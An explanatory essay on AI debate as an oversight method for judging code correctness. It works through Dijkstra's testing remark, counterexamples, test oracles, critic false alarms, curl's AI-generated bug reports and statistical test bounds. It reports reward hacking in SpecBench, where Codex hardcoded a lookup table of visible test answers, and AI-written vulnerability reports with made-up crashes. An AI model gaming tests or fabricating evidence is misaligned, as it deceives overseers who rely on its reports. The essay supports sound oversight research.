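# Showing a bug and certifying that there is none in AI debates about code

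## What did Dijkstra claim about testing, and what is an AI debate about code?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people in charge of them. Two models argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, decides which is right. In a debate about whether a program is correct, one model, the defender (some papers say proposer, prover or Alice), argues that it is. The other, the attacker (also critic, estimator or Bob), looks for faults.

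The attacker can win by showing one input on which the program goes wrong, while the defender has to maintain that no such input exists. Successful runs can't establish that unless they cover every possible input. Programmers met this difficulty decades before anyone proposed AI debate. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described it in 1969 in a sentence that people still quote.

### The remark and its sources

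Dijkstra said "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" at a software engineering conference held near Rome in the last week of October 1969 and sponsored by the NATO Science Committee. In *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the edited record of the conference, his remark follows a disagreement between Tony Hoare and Alan Perlis. Hoare said one can readily prove that both exhaustive testing and sampling are futile, so tests should serve to establish the starting points of a proof by induction. Perlis thought that much of the complexity of programs is spurious and that a number of test cases, properly studied, will exhaust the problem, though choosing them is the hard part.

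The editors sorted the transcribed discussion under headings, so Dijkstra may not have been answering Perlis at the time, though his remark reads as a reply in print. A few lines later, Peter Lucas describes an error in a PL/I compiler that a proof revealed after the compiler's writers and the product tests had missed it. Someone asks how often such obscure errors occur in practice, and Lucas answers that nobody knows and that this is the point.

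The better-known wording is longer and slightly older. In *Structured programming*, his August 1969 working paper for the conference, Dijkstra wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In the next sentence, which people seldom quote, he concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the text of the program.

Most people cite a different text, *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), where the same sentence stands alone at the end of a section as a "corollary". The inner title page of the *Notes* is also dated August 1969, but the text in circulation is the second edition, from April 1970, so the working paper is safer evidence for the earlier date. In the 1972 book version, the sentence is on page 6.

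Dijkstra kept using the line, with small changes. He never complained that tests are bad at finding faults, and in a December 1969 lecture, *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge*, he acknowledged that testing shows the presence of bugs "very effectively".

### The multiplier, and an exception

Behind the remark stands a piece of arithmetic. Dijkstra's university in Eindhoven had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and in the *Notes* Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that the circuit worked. Each factor can take 2²⁷ values, which makes 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 million billion. That is a finite number, and the naive answer is to try them all. At some tens of microseconds each, the job takes more than 10,000 years. A lecture text, Dijkstra's *On the reliability of programs*, has the sum in full: at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second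 the test needs 2⁴⁰ seconds, which Dijkstra rounds to 30,000 years. (It is closer to 35,000, but nothing hangs on it.)

The machine will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Dijkstra concluded from this that the circuit must get every pair right, even though most errors would never matter. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" has stopped thinking about particular values, which is safe only if the circuit is correct for all of them. Testing a sample of pairs is not enough, because it can miss whole classes of critical cases.

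The word "never" is too strong for this argument. Dijkstra objects to trying every input because there is no time for it. If the set of allowed inputs is finite and small enough to run through, testing can show the absence of bugs. Dijkstra comes close to saying so when he says that, if we treat a mechanism as a black box and look only at what goes in and what comes out, the only way to be convinced that it works is to try all possible inputs and check all the outputs.

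Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, takes Dijkstra's claim as a quip that Dijkstra knew was not absolutely true. Wayne adds that tests also prove the absence of bugs for the inputs they cover, which may be the only inputs users care about. For example, a date function that passes its tests for every date within 10,000 years of today is good enough for most purposes.

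Whether the exception applies in practice depends on the number of possible inputs. A function that takes one 32-bit number has 2³² possible inputs, a little under 4.3 billion. Testing them all would take about three days at the speed of Dijkstra's multiplier, or four seconds at a billion runs a second. If the function took two 32-bit numbers, the test would take 585 years even at the faster speed, and most programs take far more input than that.

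Dijkstra's own solution was to read the program instead of treating it as a black box. A reader can sometimes argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too, which reduces the number of tests needed. At its limit, this approach leads to a formal proof, which requires no tests.

### Two claims and one input

A specification states what a program must do, in formal notation or ordinary language. It defines which inputs are allowed and which outputs are acceptable for each. A test is one run of the program on one chosen input, together with a verdict on the output. The source of the verdict is called the test oracle. It can be a table of expected answers, an older trusted program, or a person looking at the screen. A test is only as reliable as its oracle. For example, if the oracle is a copy of the faulty program being tested, every test passes.

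Code is correct only relative to a specification, and specifications can contain mistakes. Wayne's article, for example, specifies a function that returns the element just before x in a list. While checking the article, Wayne noticed that for the list [a, r, x, r], the specification rules out the correct answer, r.

Now write X for the set of allowed inputs, P(x) for the output of the program on input x, and S(x, y) for "y is an acceptable output for x". (A run that never ends counts as unacceptable.) The two claims are then:

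- There is a bug: ∃x ∈ X such that S(x, P(x)) is false.
- There is no bug: ∀x ∈ X, S(x, P(x)) is true.

"There is a bug" and "there is no bug" are negations of each other, so exactly one of them holds for any program and specification, but they differ in what it takes to prove them. A single x with an unacceptable output, called a counterexample, proves that there is a bug. A list of passing tests x₁, …, xₙ proves only that the program gives acceptable outputs on those n inputs. It proves that there is no bug only if it covers all of X.

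Mathematicians accept that one counterexample refutes a conjecture. Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, complained that when a program fails, its programmer instead pleads that it was only a very, very special case.

### A function that fails once

The short function below looks right but is wrong on exactly one input. According to its specification, it must return the absolute value of every 32-bit signed integer.

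```
function abs(x):        // x and the result are 32-bit signed integers
    if x < 0 then return -x
    else return x
```

Thirty-two bits give 4,294,967,296 different patterns. Half of them represent negative numbers, and the other half represent zero and the positive numbers, so there is one fewer positive number than negative. The range runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and the lowest number has no positive counterpart.

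To negate a number, an ordinary machine flips every bit and adds one. The pattern for −2,147,483,648 is a one followed by 31 zeros. Flipping gives a zero followed by 31 ones, and adding one restores the original pattern. The function therefore returns −2,147,483,648 unchanged instead of its absolute value. It is correct on the other 4,294,967,295 inputs.

The correct answer, 2,147,483,648, is too large for a 32-bit signed integer. One repair is to return a 64-bit number. Another is to exclude this input from the specification. The function would then be correct without any change to its code, because whether it has a bug depends on the specification as much as on the code.

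Dijkstra used nearly the same line of code. In both the December 1969 lecture and the July 1970 essay, he says a programmer should simply read "if x < 0 then x := -x" as "replace x by its absolute value". He also warns in both that the way a machine stores negative numbers can break a line that looks correct. His example is a test for even numbers that goes wrong on machines that use one's complement to store negative numbers. The absolute-value line is safe on those machines because their range of integers is symmetric around zero.

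### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that humans cannot judge unaided. A human who could not write a good answer may still recognise one, but the answer to a harder question may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to notice. The paper proposed training a second model to point out the flaw. The first model then replies, and the two continue until the dispute is reduced to something the human can decide.

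In the simplest version, both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for instance the one that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and each model is trained to raise its own chance of winning. Neither has to defend an assigned side, and both may give the same answer.

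The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one dispute, which the debaters picked out by looking for each other's weakest point, instead of surveying every destination and its merits.

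Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, should push both debaters towards it. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with a theorem about perfect players, but they treated the claim itself as empirical and said it could hold in some settings and fail in others.

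Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, received only the six pixels that the debaters revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and it sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when given six pixels from a debate.

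The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, which kept the honest debater from showing that a stroke was missing. To refute the claim that a 5 is an 8, for example, the honest debater would want to reveal a blank spot where the 8 would have a stroke.

They also made it a condition that the debaters be about equally strong, which matters a great deal for code. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong by construction, but they may share blind spots.

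In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model wrote solutions to 976 competitive-programming problems and argued for them. A critic commented on each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic was free to agree or disagree, so both sides could win or both could lose, and the game was no longer zero-sum. The judge saw the problem and the whole program, and a good critic added something definite to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

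Debate improved the verdicts on code for one of three pairings of debater and judge, compared with having the judge hear only the program's author. The gain was 7 or 14 percentage points, depending on the prompt, on a score that gives correct and incorrect programs equal weight. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairings. Results outside code are also uneven. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate about a scientific or technical claim raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain.

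### The same debate twice

Suppose two models debate whether the absolute-value function meets its specification. The defender argues by cases that it does. If x is zero or positive, the function returns x, which is its own absolute value. If x is negative, the function returns −x, which is positive and has the same size. There are no other cases. A judge who knows school arithmetic but little about computers will probably find this convincing.

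The attacker answers with one number, −2,147,483,648. The judge runs the function on it and sees a negative result, without having to follow the defender's argument, know how machines store integers, or trust the attacker. The defender can object that the specification was not meant to include this input, or that the input is a special case. The attacker wins either way, because the wording of the specification includes it. The exchange is a clear example of refuting a lie being easier than telling one.

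In a second run of the debate, the attacker misses the number. It tries 0, 1 and −1, a few thousand random values, and the largest positive number, and every output is right. With no counterexample, the attacker concedes or objects about edge cases without naming one. The judge decides for the defender, which is then rewarded in training for a false claim. The defender was not necessarily lying, since it may have missed the number too. A refutation existed that was eleven characters long and trivial to check. But the central claim of debate depends on an opponent who finds the refutation, and the shortness of this one did not make it easier to find among four billion candidates.

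Suppose the debate had instead been about the repaired program, with the 64-bit result. The defender could make the same argument, and this time it would be sound. The attacker could try the same inputs, get the same outputs and give up at the same point. The judge would then have an identical transcript, but about a correct program. How much should the judge believe the defender when the attacker finds no bug?

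## What does a failing test prove?

Knowing what a successful attack proves makes it easier to judge an attack that finds nothing. The attacker won the first debate about the absolute-value function with a single run, but that run showed only that the function returns −2,147,483,648 when given −2,147,483,648. Whether this is a bug depends on things that running the code cannot show.

In the notation used earlier, running the program gives the judge P(x), while X and S come from the specification. If the specification is precise enough for a computer to apply X and S, the counterexample is a certificate, meaning evidence that a judge can check mechanically without trusting whoever supplied it. Most specifications are written in ordinary language, and for those the computer can check only P(x).

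A judge sometimes can't check even a failing test, because the program may never stop running. In practice, the specification needs a time limit.

### What the judge has to establish

A failing test proves a bug only if the program is required to handle the input. The specification in the debate covered every 32-bit signed integer, so the smallest one counts. A failure on a 40-bit number would not have proved a bug, because the specification did not cover it.

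The output must also be wrong, and the attacker's word is not enough for that. This condition causes most of the trouble in practice.

The judge must be able to reproduce the failure. If the judge copies the absolute-value function into Python, it correctly returns 2,147,483,648, because Python's integers grow as needed. The C standard leaves the result of this negation undefined, so two compilers may treat the same line differently. The attacker therefore has to name the language, compiler and settings along with the input. Some programs also depend on the clock, random numbers or the order in which parallel tasks finish. They may fail once in a thousand runs on the same input, so the judge needs a way to recreate the conditions, or at least a count of failures.

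A failing test proves a bug only if the code under review caused the failure. The repaired function, for example, returns a 64-bit number. If the attacker's test stores that number in a 32-bit variable before checking it, the value becomes −2,147,483,648 and the test fails even though the program is correct.

The fault can also lie in code that calls the function. Suppose a Java program sorts items into ten buckets by taking a number's absolute value and then the remainder after dividing by ten. For the smallest integer the remainder is −8, and the program crashes because there is no bucket −8. (With sixteen buckets the remainder is 0 and the program doesn't crash.) Error Prone, a tool that looks for mistakes in Java code, warns about programs of this kind. Its *MathAbsoluteNegative* page advises programmers who need positive numbers to consider other methods, which treats the mistake as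 the caller's. The crash is a counterexample in a debate about the bucket program, but not in one about Java's absolute-value function.

Finally, the failure must matter for the decision. One real violation is enough to show that a function does not meet its specification, but it may be irrelevant to whether a program has a security hole.

### One input, several specifications

Java's built-in function Math.abs returns the same negative number as the function in the debate. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a change record from the project that develops Java, calls this "surprising, but true". The developers left Math.abs unchanged and, in Java 15, added absExact, which throws an exception (stops with an error) on the smallest integer. They hoped it would help remove bugs in this easily overlooked case.

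The older function's documentation includes a note that the result for the smallest integer is that same negative value. However, OpenJDK's description of the return value is "the absolute value of the argument", with no exception. An attacker could quote that description, and a defender could respond with the note. The note should take precedence because it deals with this input specifically, but a judge who sees only the attacker's quotation would reach the wrong verdict.

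The verdict on the same output therefore changes with the specification:

| Specification | Required result for −2,147,483,648 | Is the output −2,147,483,648 a bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of every 32-bit signed integer | 2,147,483,648 | Yes |
| Java's Math.abs, including the note | −2,147,483,648 | No |
| Java's absExact | An exception | Yes |
| Absolute value, smallest integer excluded | None | No |

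Programmers of the D language argued about the same input in 2019, after someone reported the function's result as wrong in Dlang's *Bug 20205*. The maintainers had to withdraw a first fix because it would have caused confusion and broken code. One commenter thought a note in the documentation would suffice. Another called the existing behaviour bad design and wanted the function to return an unsigned number, which can hold the correct answer. They all agreed on what the function returned, so running it again would not have settled the argument.

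### Who knows the right output?

For many programs nobody has the right answers at hand. Testers call this the test oracle problem. If there were already a quick and trusted way to compute the output, there would often be little reason to write the program. Attackers make do with partial oracles, each of which misses something. The absolute-value function shows how:

- A crash is a clear sign of failure and needs almost no specification, but this function never crashes.
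- A general property can replace the exact answer. "The result is never negative" exposes the bug. "x and −x give the same result" does not, because negating the smallest integer leaves it unchanged.
- A second program can supply answers for comparison. Java's Math.abs would agree with the function on all 4,294,967,296 inputs, including the one that both get wrong under the debate's specification.
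- The tester can write down an expected value. Someone who assumes that the answer must fit into 32 bits might write 2,147,483,647, the largest number available. The faulty function fails that test, but so does the repaired one.

In the last case, a wrong test exposes a real bug by luck. The judge should therefore check whether the program's output violates the specification, not whether it matches the number the attacker expected. This matters even more when several outputs are acceptable. If a program must find a shortest route between two towns and two routes are equally short, a test that accepts only one will fail a correct program that returns the other.

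A model that writes a test can make all these mistakes, because it often has to work out the expected value without running code. One way around this is to leave the expected value out. In *DebateCoder* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), two models each write a solution to a programming problem, and each then writes an input, with no expected output, meant to break the other's solution. Each model's input has to run without error on that model's own program. The system then runs it on both programs and shows both models the results.

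If the problem has only one right answer and the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but the difference does not show which. If the outputs agree, both programs may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues did not use a model as judge, but they still needed trusted answers, so after each round they ran both programs on half of the benchmark's own tests and used the results to decide when to stop. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 56% of the easier problems in a set of competition tasks, against 39% with two earlier debate methods. This result concerns writing better code and leaves open how well a judge could settle a disputed test without the benchmark's answers.

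### Critics that invent bugs

In the best-known early experiment with model critics, the critic wrote comments in prose, without tests. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in ChatGPT's code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. This solved the oracle problem for the experiment, since the people who rated a critique knew which bug it should mention.

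CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each task. It also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial issues much more often than the human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, and wrote more complete critiques than unaided reviewers.

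Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance was best. In a debate, the best balance depends partly on how heavily the attacker is penalised for a false claim. If there is no penalty, the attacker should list every fault it can think of and leave the judge to sort them out.

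That experiment is more than two years old and its models are outdated, but newer critics still flag correct code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a model from one company audited short Python functions written by a model from another. All the functions had passed the tests that came with the task, and a hidden test suite determined which were correct. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 30% of the defective functions and 16% of the correct ones.

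Dong then examined 20 flagged functions that had passed the hidden tests, taking concrete inputs from the auditor's written findings and comparing each function's output with that of a reference solution. In nine cases the outputs agreed on every input, so the complaint had no support. In another nine the findings contained no valid input, so running the code could not confirm or refute them. In the remaining two the outputs differed, so the auditor may have noticed something that the hidden tests had missed. The sample is small, but the nine complaints that could not be tested show why the judge should insist on an input.

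Some false alarms occur because the auditor checks code against the wrong specification. In a second experiment, Dong used scientific programming problems split into steps and showed the auditor the code for a single step. When the task text opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because they did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the text to make clear that the code only had to complete its step, the auditor flagged 36.0% of the same programs. It also flagged fewer of the defective programs, down from 87.7% to 72.8%.

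The official tests can be wrong too. Dong cites an expert audit by Hu and colleagues (2026) of the same benchmark. The audit found specifications that contradict themselves and tolerances so tight that they reject correct solutions. An attacker or a defender who objects to such a program's "failure" may be right.

### What happened at curl

The curl project has faced these problems when judging real bug reports. curl is a program and software library for transferring data over networks, with more than twenty billion installations. From April 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities, and by January 2026 it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Tag Archives*, a collection of his blog posts, that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%,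 as people submitted unchecked reports written by AI models.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one of these reports. The faulty function it described did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session that supposedly recorded the crash was made up. The report looked like a reproduction but contained only text. An attacker in a debate can likewise type out output that the program never produced, so the judge has to run the program independently.

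Debunking a report took far longer than inventing it. Three or four members of the security team worked on each report, and each person spent between half an hour and three hours on it. Stenberg had noticed earlier that the long, well-written reports took up the most time. The worst ones did little harm because the team could dismiss them in minutes.

The curl project first tried to find out which reporters were using AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, it made them declare this on a form. That worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account. At the end of January 2026 the project abolished the rewards and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports. It had no such trouble with proposed code changes. Stenberg thinks this is because about 200 automatic jobs build and test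 each change, and nobody has to look at it until those jobs pass.

The invented reports then almost disappeared. By April 2026 curl was back on HackerOne. Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that it was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15 to 16% of the new reports were real vulnerabilities. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the end of the rewards, since the models were also improving. In October, Stenberg added in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reports now often came with good reproducers, which are small programs or commands that trigger the fault. Writing one used to be a hard part of the reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two".

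The arguments are now mostly about whether a fault matters. In May, curl received a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a scan with Anthropic's model Mythos. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the security team accepted one of them and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were shortcomings that were already documented, like the negative result of Math.abs.

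A larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with reproducers, arrived in November from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The wrong one had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

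Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% matched the scanner's classification. Either figure could measure the attacker's accuracy, depending on the question in dispute. The line between a bug and a vulnerability also depends partly on policy, and curl had recently raised its requirements for the lowest severity level.

The line became stricter partly because models kept finding strange combinations of options that do something unexpected but that hardly anyone would use. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from 26 October reporters should submit all but the serious vulnerabilities in public, where others could help assess them. He explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that if the maintainers decide a report describes an ordinary bug, anyone can object, and a convincing argument reopens the case. Under curl's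 *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security team must also explain every rejection.

### Admitting a counterexample, and answering one

A debate about code could adopt similar rules:

1. Before the debate, both sides receive the same program, specification and running environment, and the judge states the question to be decided.
2. The attacker submits a concrete input and the instructions for running it. The judge's own system does the run, and an output quoted by a debater counts for nothing.
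3. The attacker quotes the part of the specification that allows the input and the part that the output violates. If a program can check either point, it does.
4. If repeated runs give different results, the attacker has to supply the conditions that produce the failure or show how often it occurs.
5. The attacker may submit only a few counterexamples, or loses something for each one that fails, so that a long list of guesses doesn't pay.

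A complaint in prose can still be useful under these rules, because it may help the judge decide where to look and because some faults are hard to trigger on demand. Dong's system marks a finding as "verified" if code can reproduce it and as "raised" if it is only a model's reading. A raised finding on its own either blocks the change or goes to a person, depending on a setting.

The defender has several legitimate replies. It can point to a clause that excludes the input, or to one that permits the output, as Java's note does. It can show that the failure doesn't occur in the agreed environment, or that the error is in the test or some other code. Each reply needs the same kind of evidence as the attack. For example, a defender who says the test is wrong should supply a corrected test that the program passes on the same input.

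"Nobody would ever do that" is a good reply when the question is whether a bug endangers users, which is how curl's maintainers use it, but it doesn't address whether the program meets a specification that covers the input. A defender that offers a repair has conceded that the original program has the bug, and the repaired program needs a new debate.

The defender may also argue that the specification doesn't cover the case, as seems true of many of the defects that Dong's auditor missed. If the judge agrees, neither side should win on that input, because a win would reward a debater for guessing a rule that did not exist when the debate began. Whoever wrote the specification has to say what the program should do, and the answer should apply to later debates.

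## What does a passing test suite prove?

A defender who faces no counterexample will usually offer a list of tests that the program passes. Passing them is probabilistic evidence about how the program handles other inputs. The strength of that evidence depends on how the tester chose the test inputs and whether the program's author knew them in advance.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use. If a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution, the program handles each one correctly with probability 1 − p, and all n correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

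For a bad program this number is tiny. If p is 10%, a hundred clean runs in a row have a probability of about 0.003%. The tester can therefore rule out every p for which a clean record would have a probability below 5%. The borderline value satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on at most 0.3% of inputs.

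The 95% describes the method. A program with a failure rate above the bound would pass every test at most one time in twenty. The chance that this particular program is below the bound also depends on how reliable such programs usually are, so it may not be 95%.

The absolute-value function from the debate fails on one of 2³² possible inputs. If a tester picks 1,000 inputs uniformly at random, the chance of hitting that one is 1,000/2³², or about 2.3 in ten million. The tester will almost certainly see no failures and report a failure rate of at most 0.3%. The true rate is far below that, but the function still has a bug. For a 95% chance of finding it, the tester would need about 12.9 billion random draws, three times the number of possible inputs. Random draws repeat inputs, so it would be quicker to try every input once.

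### When someone picks the input

A failure rate is an average over a mix of inputs, so it means little once somebody chooses the input on purpose. An attacker who knows that the function fails on −2,147,483,648 can make it fail every time. Likewise, a security hole in real software may open for only one input in four billion, but an attacker who knows that input can exploit it reliably.

Testers choose inputs on purpose too. An experienced tester would try the smallest integer early, since programs often fail at the ends of a range. Five well-chosen inputs can therefore be better at finding bugs than a million random ones. But the 3/n bound requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply to most test suites, which consist of hand-picked inputs. A defender might instead quote such a suite's coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but no formula converts coverage into a failure rate.

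### Programs that must almost never fail

Even with proper random sampling, making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what this means for programs on which lives depend. Their example is a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.

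Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, the tester would need to run the system three times as long without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence.

One shortcut Butler and Finelli considered is to measure the failure rate as programmers remove bugs and then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

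Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than the system runs in use. The figure of 1.14 million years is based on ten inputs a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs in total. A small function that takes a nanosecond per input would get through them in about four days. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and handles them quickly. They argue that flight controls and similar systems have no such idle time between inputs, and that checking whether each output is right may take longer than producing it. Their result therefore rules out statistical evidence for an autopilot, but not for every function that two models might debate.

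According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating its most demanding class of systems, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Shared blind spots

A second program, written separately from the same specification, can easily supply answers for millions of random tests. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Engineers have used the same reasoning to build systems that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote.

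Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student, before it entered the experiment.

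Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and every version succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs, which fits the 1.5% limit that the rule of three gives for 200 clean runs. But the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would. On some inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once. Butler and Finelli report an average failure rate of 0.07% for the experiment. At that rate, eight of 27 independent programs would practically never fail on the same input in a million runs.

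Knight and Leveson had suspected this beforehand. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people who work separately still tend to make the same mistakes, for example at boundary values. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the attacks misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli add that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

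The question has come back because language models make it easy to produce extra versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If the same model writes all of them, their mistakes are likely to overlap at least as much as the students' did.

A programmer's tests can miss a bug because of the same oversight that caused it. A programmer who forgets that the smallest integer has no positive counterpart will write the faulty function and also leave that integer out of the tests, so the tests pass. A defender's own tests are therefore weaker evidence than equally good tests from someone else, even if the defender is honest.

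### Code fitted to its tests

The 3/n bound also requires that nobody chose the program because it passed these particular tests. Suppose a search produces a thousand candidate programs, each of which fails on 2% of inputs, and runs them all on the same 300 random tests. Each candidate has a 0.23% chance of passing every test, so about two will pass by luck. The rule of three would put their failure rate at no more than 1%, when it is actually 2%. A coding agent that can read the tests can pass them much more easily, by revising its program to fit them.

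*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such agents drift from the specification. Its 30 tasks ranged from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a specification in ordinary language and visible tests, most of which exercised one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

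In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table 2,900 lines long. It then submitted a program that recognised each test program and looked up the answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because its visible score was higher.

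Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. A more typical agent built a database with separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count every gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the measure instead of the goal. That label seems too harsh for a program that only failed harder tests. The motive makes no difference to a judge, because in both cases the defender could truthfully report a perfect score on the visible tests.

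A large public test suite can also have gaps. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000 lines of Claude's C Compiler under human supervision. The compiler passes the entire GCC torture test suite, more than 900 C programs that developers use to check production compilers. It scored only 83.3% on the hidden tests, mostly because it accepted programs that a compiler must reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture tests check how a compiler handles valid programs, so adding more of them would not have exposed this problem.

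Showing agents more tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap shrank by 26 points on the database task but grew by 25 on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so agents released since then have probably improved. A judge can also ask for fresh tests that the program's author has never seen, as Knight and Leveson did with their 200 tests. The reasoning behind the bound then applies again if the inputs are random, but not if they leave out a whole class of cases.

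### Patches that passed and were wrong

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, offers some evidence of how often passing tests mislead in practice. Each task gives an agent the code of a real Python project and a report of a problem that a developer once fixed, and the agent writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the developer's fix, which the agent hasn't seen. If the patch passes, it is called a plausible patch, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved.

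In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write more tests and looked for cases where an agent's patch and the developer's patch behaved differently. Two of the researchers then read the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests were too weak. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. In one, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test used data with x and y values missing together. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only x had missing values.

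In all, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Some were recorded that way because of faults in the script that read the test logs, rather than weak tests. On the tasks with inadequate tests, 28.4% of the passing patches were wrong in one version of the benchmark and 15.7% in another. These percentages exclude the remaining tasks, where the researchers found no weakness in the tests.

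*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) is more useful for an overall rate. The study covers 877 plausible patches that three agents wrote for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers had approved. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed when fixing the problem. When Wang and colleagues also ran each project's other tests, an average of 7.8% of the patches failed.

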